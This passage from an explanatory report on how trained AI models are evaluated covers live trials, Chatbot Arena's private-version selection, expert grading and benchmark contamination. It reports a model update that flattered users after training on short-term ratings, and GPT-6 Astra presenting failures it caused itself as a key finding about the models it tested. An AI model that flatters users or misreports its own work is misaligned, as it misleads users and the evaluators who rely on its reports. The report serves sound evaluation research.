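The live trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The developers had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so good ratings in the trial partly showed that the training had worked as intended. This repeated the fault that Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019, with users in place of paid labellers.

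The testers' judgments had less in common with the training signal. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, so their doubts were more informative than a similar number of clicks. But the doubts were vague, and a company that stopped every launch over unexplained unease would release very little. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

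Users' feedback after launch was still useful in this episode, because it helped to expose the fault. OpenAI did not publish the trial's size or results, and it described its explanation of the causes as an early assessment.

#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when live trials looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

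In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but less when they never discover a mistake or continue to enjoy flattery. The company also planned to let users choose from several personalities, which gives them more control but doesn't protect those who choose the most flattering one.

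### Trials, public votes and expert grading

Developers and outside researchers now have several ways to collect human verdicts on a finished model.

| Method | Who judges | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live trial | Users, on their own tasks | Whether people like the model and keep using it | Favours answers that please at once |
| Public voting site | Volunteers, comparing two unnamed models | How models from many companies compare on everyday prompts | Companies can select their entries and train for the site |
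| Expert grading | People who do the work professionally | Whether the result is good enough to use | Slow and expensive, so it covers few tasks |

#### Public voting sites

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Visitors can always ask new questions, so the test doesn't go out of date as a fixed set does.

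*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of many scores tends to overstate how good that version is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of 27 versions would beat a rival exactly half the time, and each gets 400 votes. Their measured win rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the highest would be about 55% on average. With new votes, that version's win rate would fall back towards 50%. Singh and colleagues confirmed this inflation with simulations and their own private entries.

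Access to the site's data was also unequal. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. The data is valuable because it comes from the same kind of prompts that decide the ranking. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from such prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore score higher because a company prepared it for the site, even if it isn't much better elsewhere.

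The site had also quietly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Once voters stop comparing a model with new ones, its rank relative to those newer models depends on indirect comparisons, often on older prompts, which makes the Bradley–Terry scores less reliable.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site was showing them too rarely. They disclosed this and sent their recommendations to the organisers before publishing. They wanted the site to publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and choose the pairs of models for which more votes would reduce uncertainty most. The site may have changed its rules since April 2025.

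*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model does long and consequential work. The point about long work is well founded, because a visitor who votes after a short exchange sees none. But the claim about persuasiveness goes further than the evidence, since voters may well recognise a better answer, and the distortions Singh and colleagues documented concern which models get tested and on what terms.

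#### Grading finished work

Expert graders can open the files a model produces, check the figures and compare the result with a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with Scale, human evaluators decide whether the AI's work on freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs is at least as good as a paid professional's.

The Center also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's threshold until the agent's overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of about 3%, then tried the agent on newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent still ranked the models in almost the right order, so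 it was useful for following progress but not for deciding whether the work was good enough.

The Center's explanation is that judging such work takes skill with professional software, which AI agents still lack. GPT-5.5, for example, had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude and had no textures. The Center's review process may also be a cause. An AI critic now reviews each piece of work, and the model revises it until it passes review or the budget runs out. If the critic and the judging agent miss the same faults, the revisions will remove mainly the faults that the judging agent could have caught.

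#### Hand grading and a benchmark index

The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the round's best score, 65%, is still a fail, because a manager would have sent every piece of work back. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An evaluator who read only the well-written report could easily have missed the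 mistake.

Epoch also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, yet the two roughly tied in the hand grading. A later round included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. Ranking high on the index therefore doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use.

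A single index can also hide differences between models, because strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and at Epoch, models did worst on open-ended work that called for judgement.

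Hand grading has limits too, because eleven tasks from one research group can't settle which model is better in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but rated it poor at software engineering. A company choosing between models would learn more by grading them on a sample of its own work.

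### Is the evaluation independent of the training?

Checking a trained model requires unfamiliar tasks as well as new evaluators. Mercor extended GDPval, OpenAI's public test of professional work, with tasks it had kept private. Claude Fable 5 fell from 78.6% on the public tasks to 65.3% on the extended test, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 85.2% to 57.8%. Both scores may have fallen because the new tasks were harder. Gemini's larger drop suggests that some models gained more than others from public tasks, although the new tasks may also have suited Fable 5 better. Mercor sells training data and evaluations, so it has an interest in the result.

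A reader can ask these questions about any evaluation of a trained model:

- Did the evaluators also supply the training labels or clicks, or did the developer recruit and instruct them in the same way?
- Could the developer have trained on the test prompts, or on others from the same source?
- Does the test measure anything that the reward did not, such as accuracy that an expert has checked?
- Did the evaluators have the time, tools and knowledge to find a serious mistake, and did anyone plant some to see whether they would?
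- How many versions did the developer test, and did the published winner keep its lead when new people judged it?
- If a model did the grading, did people check its verdicts on the newest models as well as on older ones?
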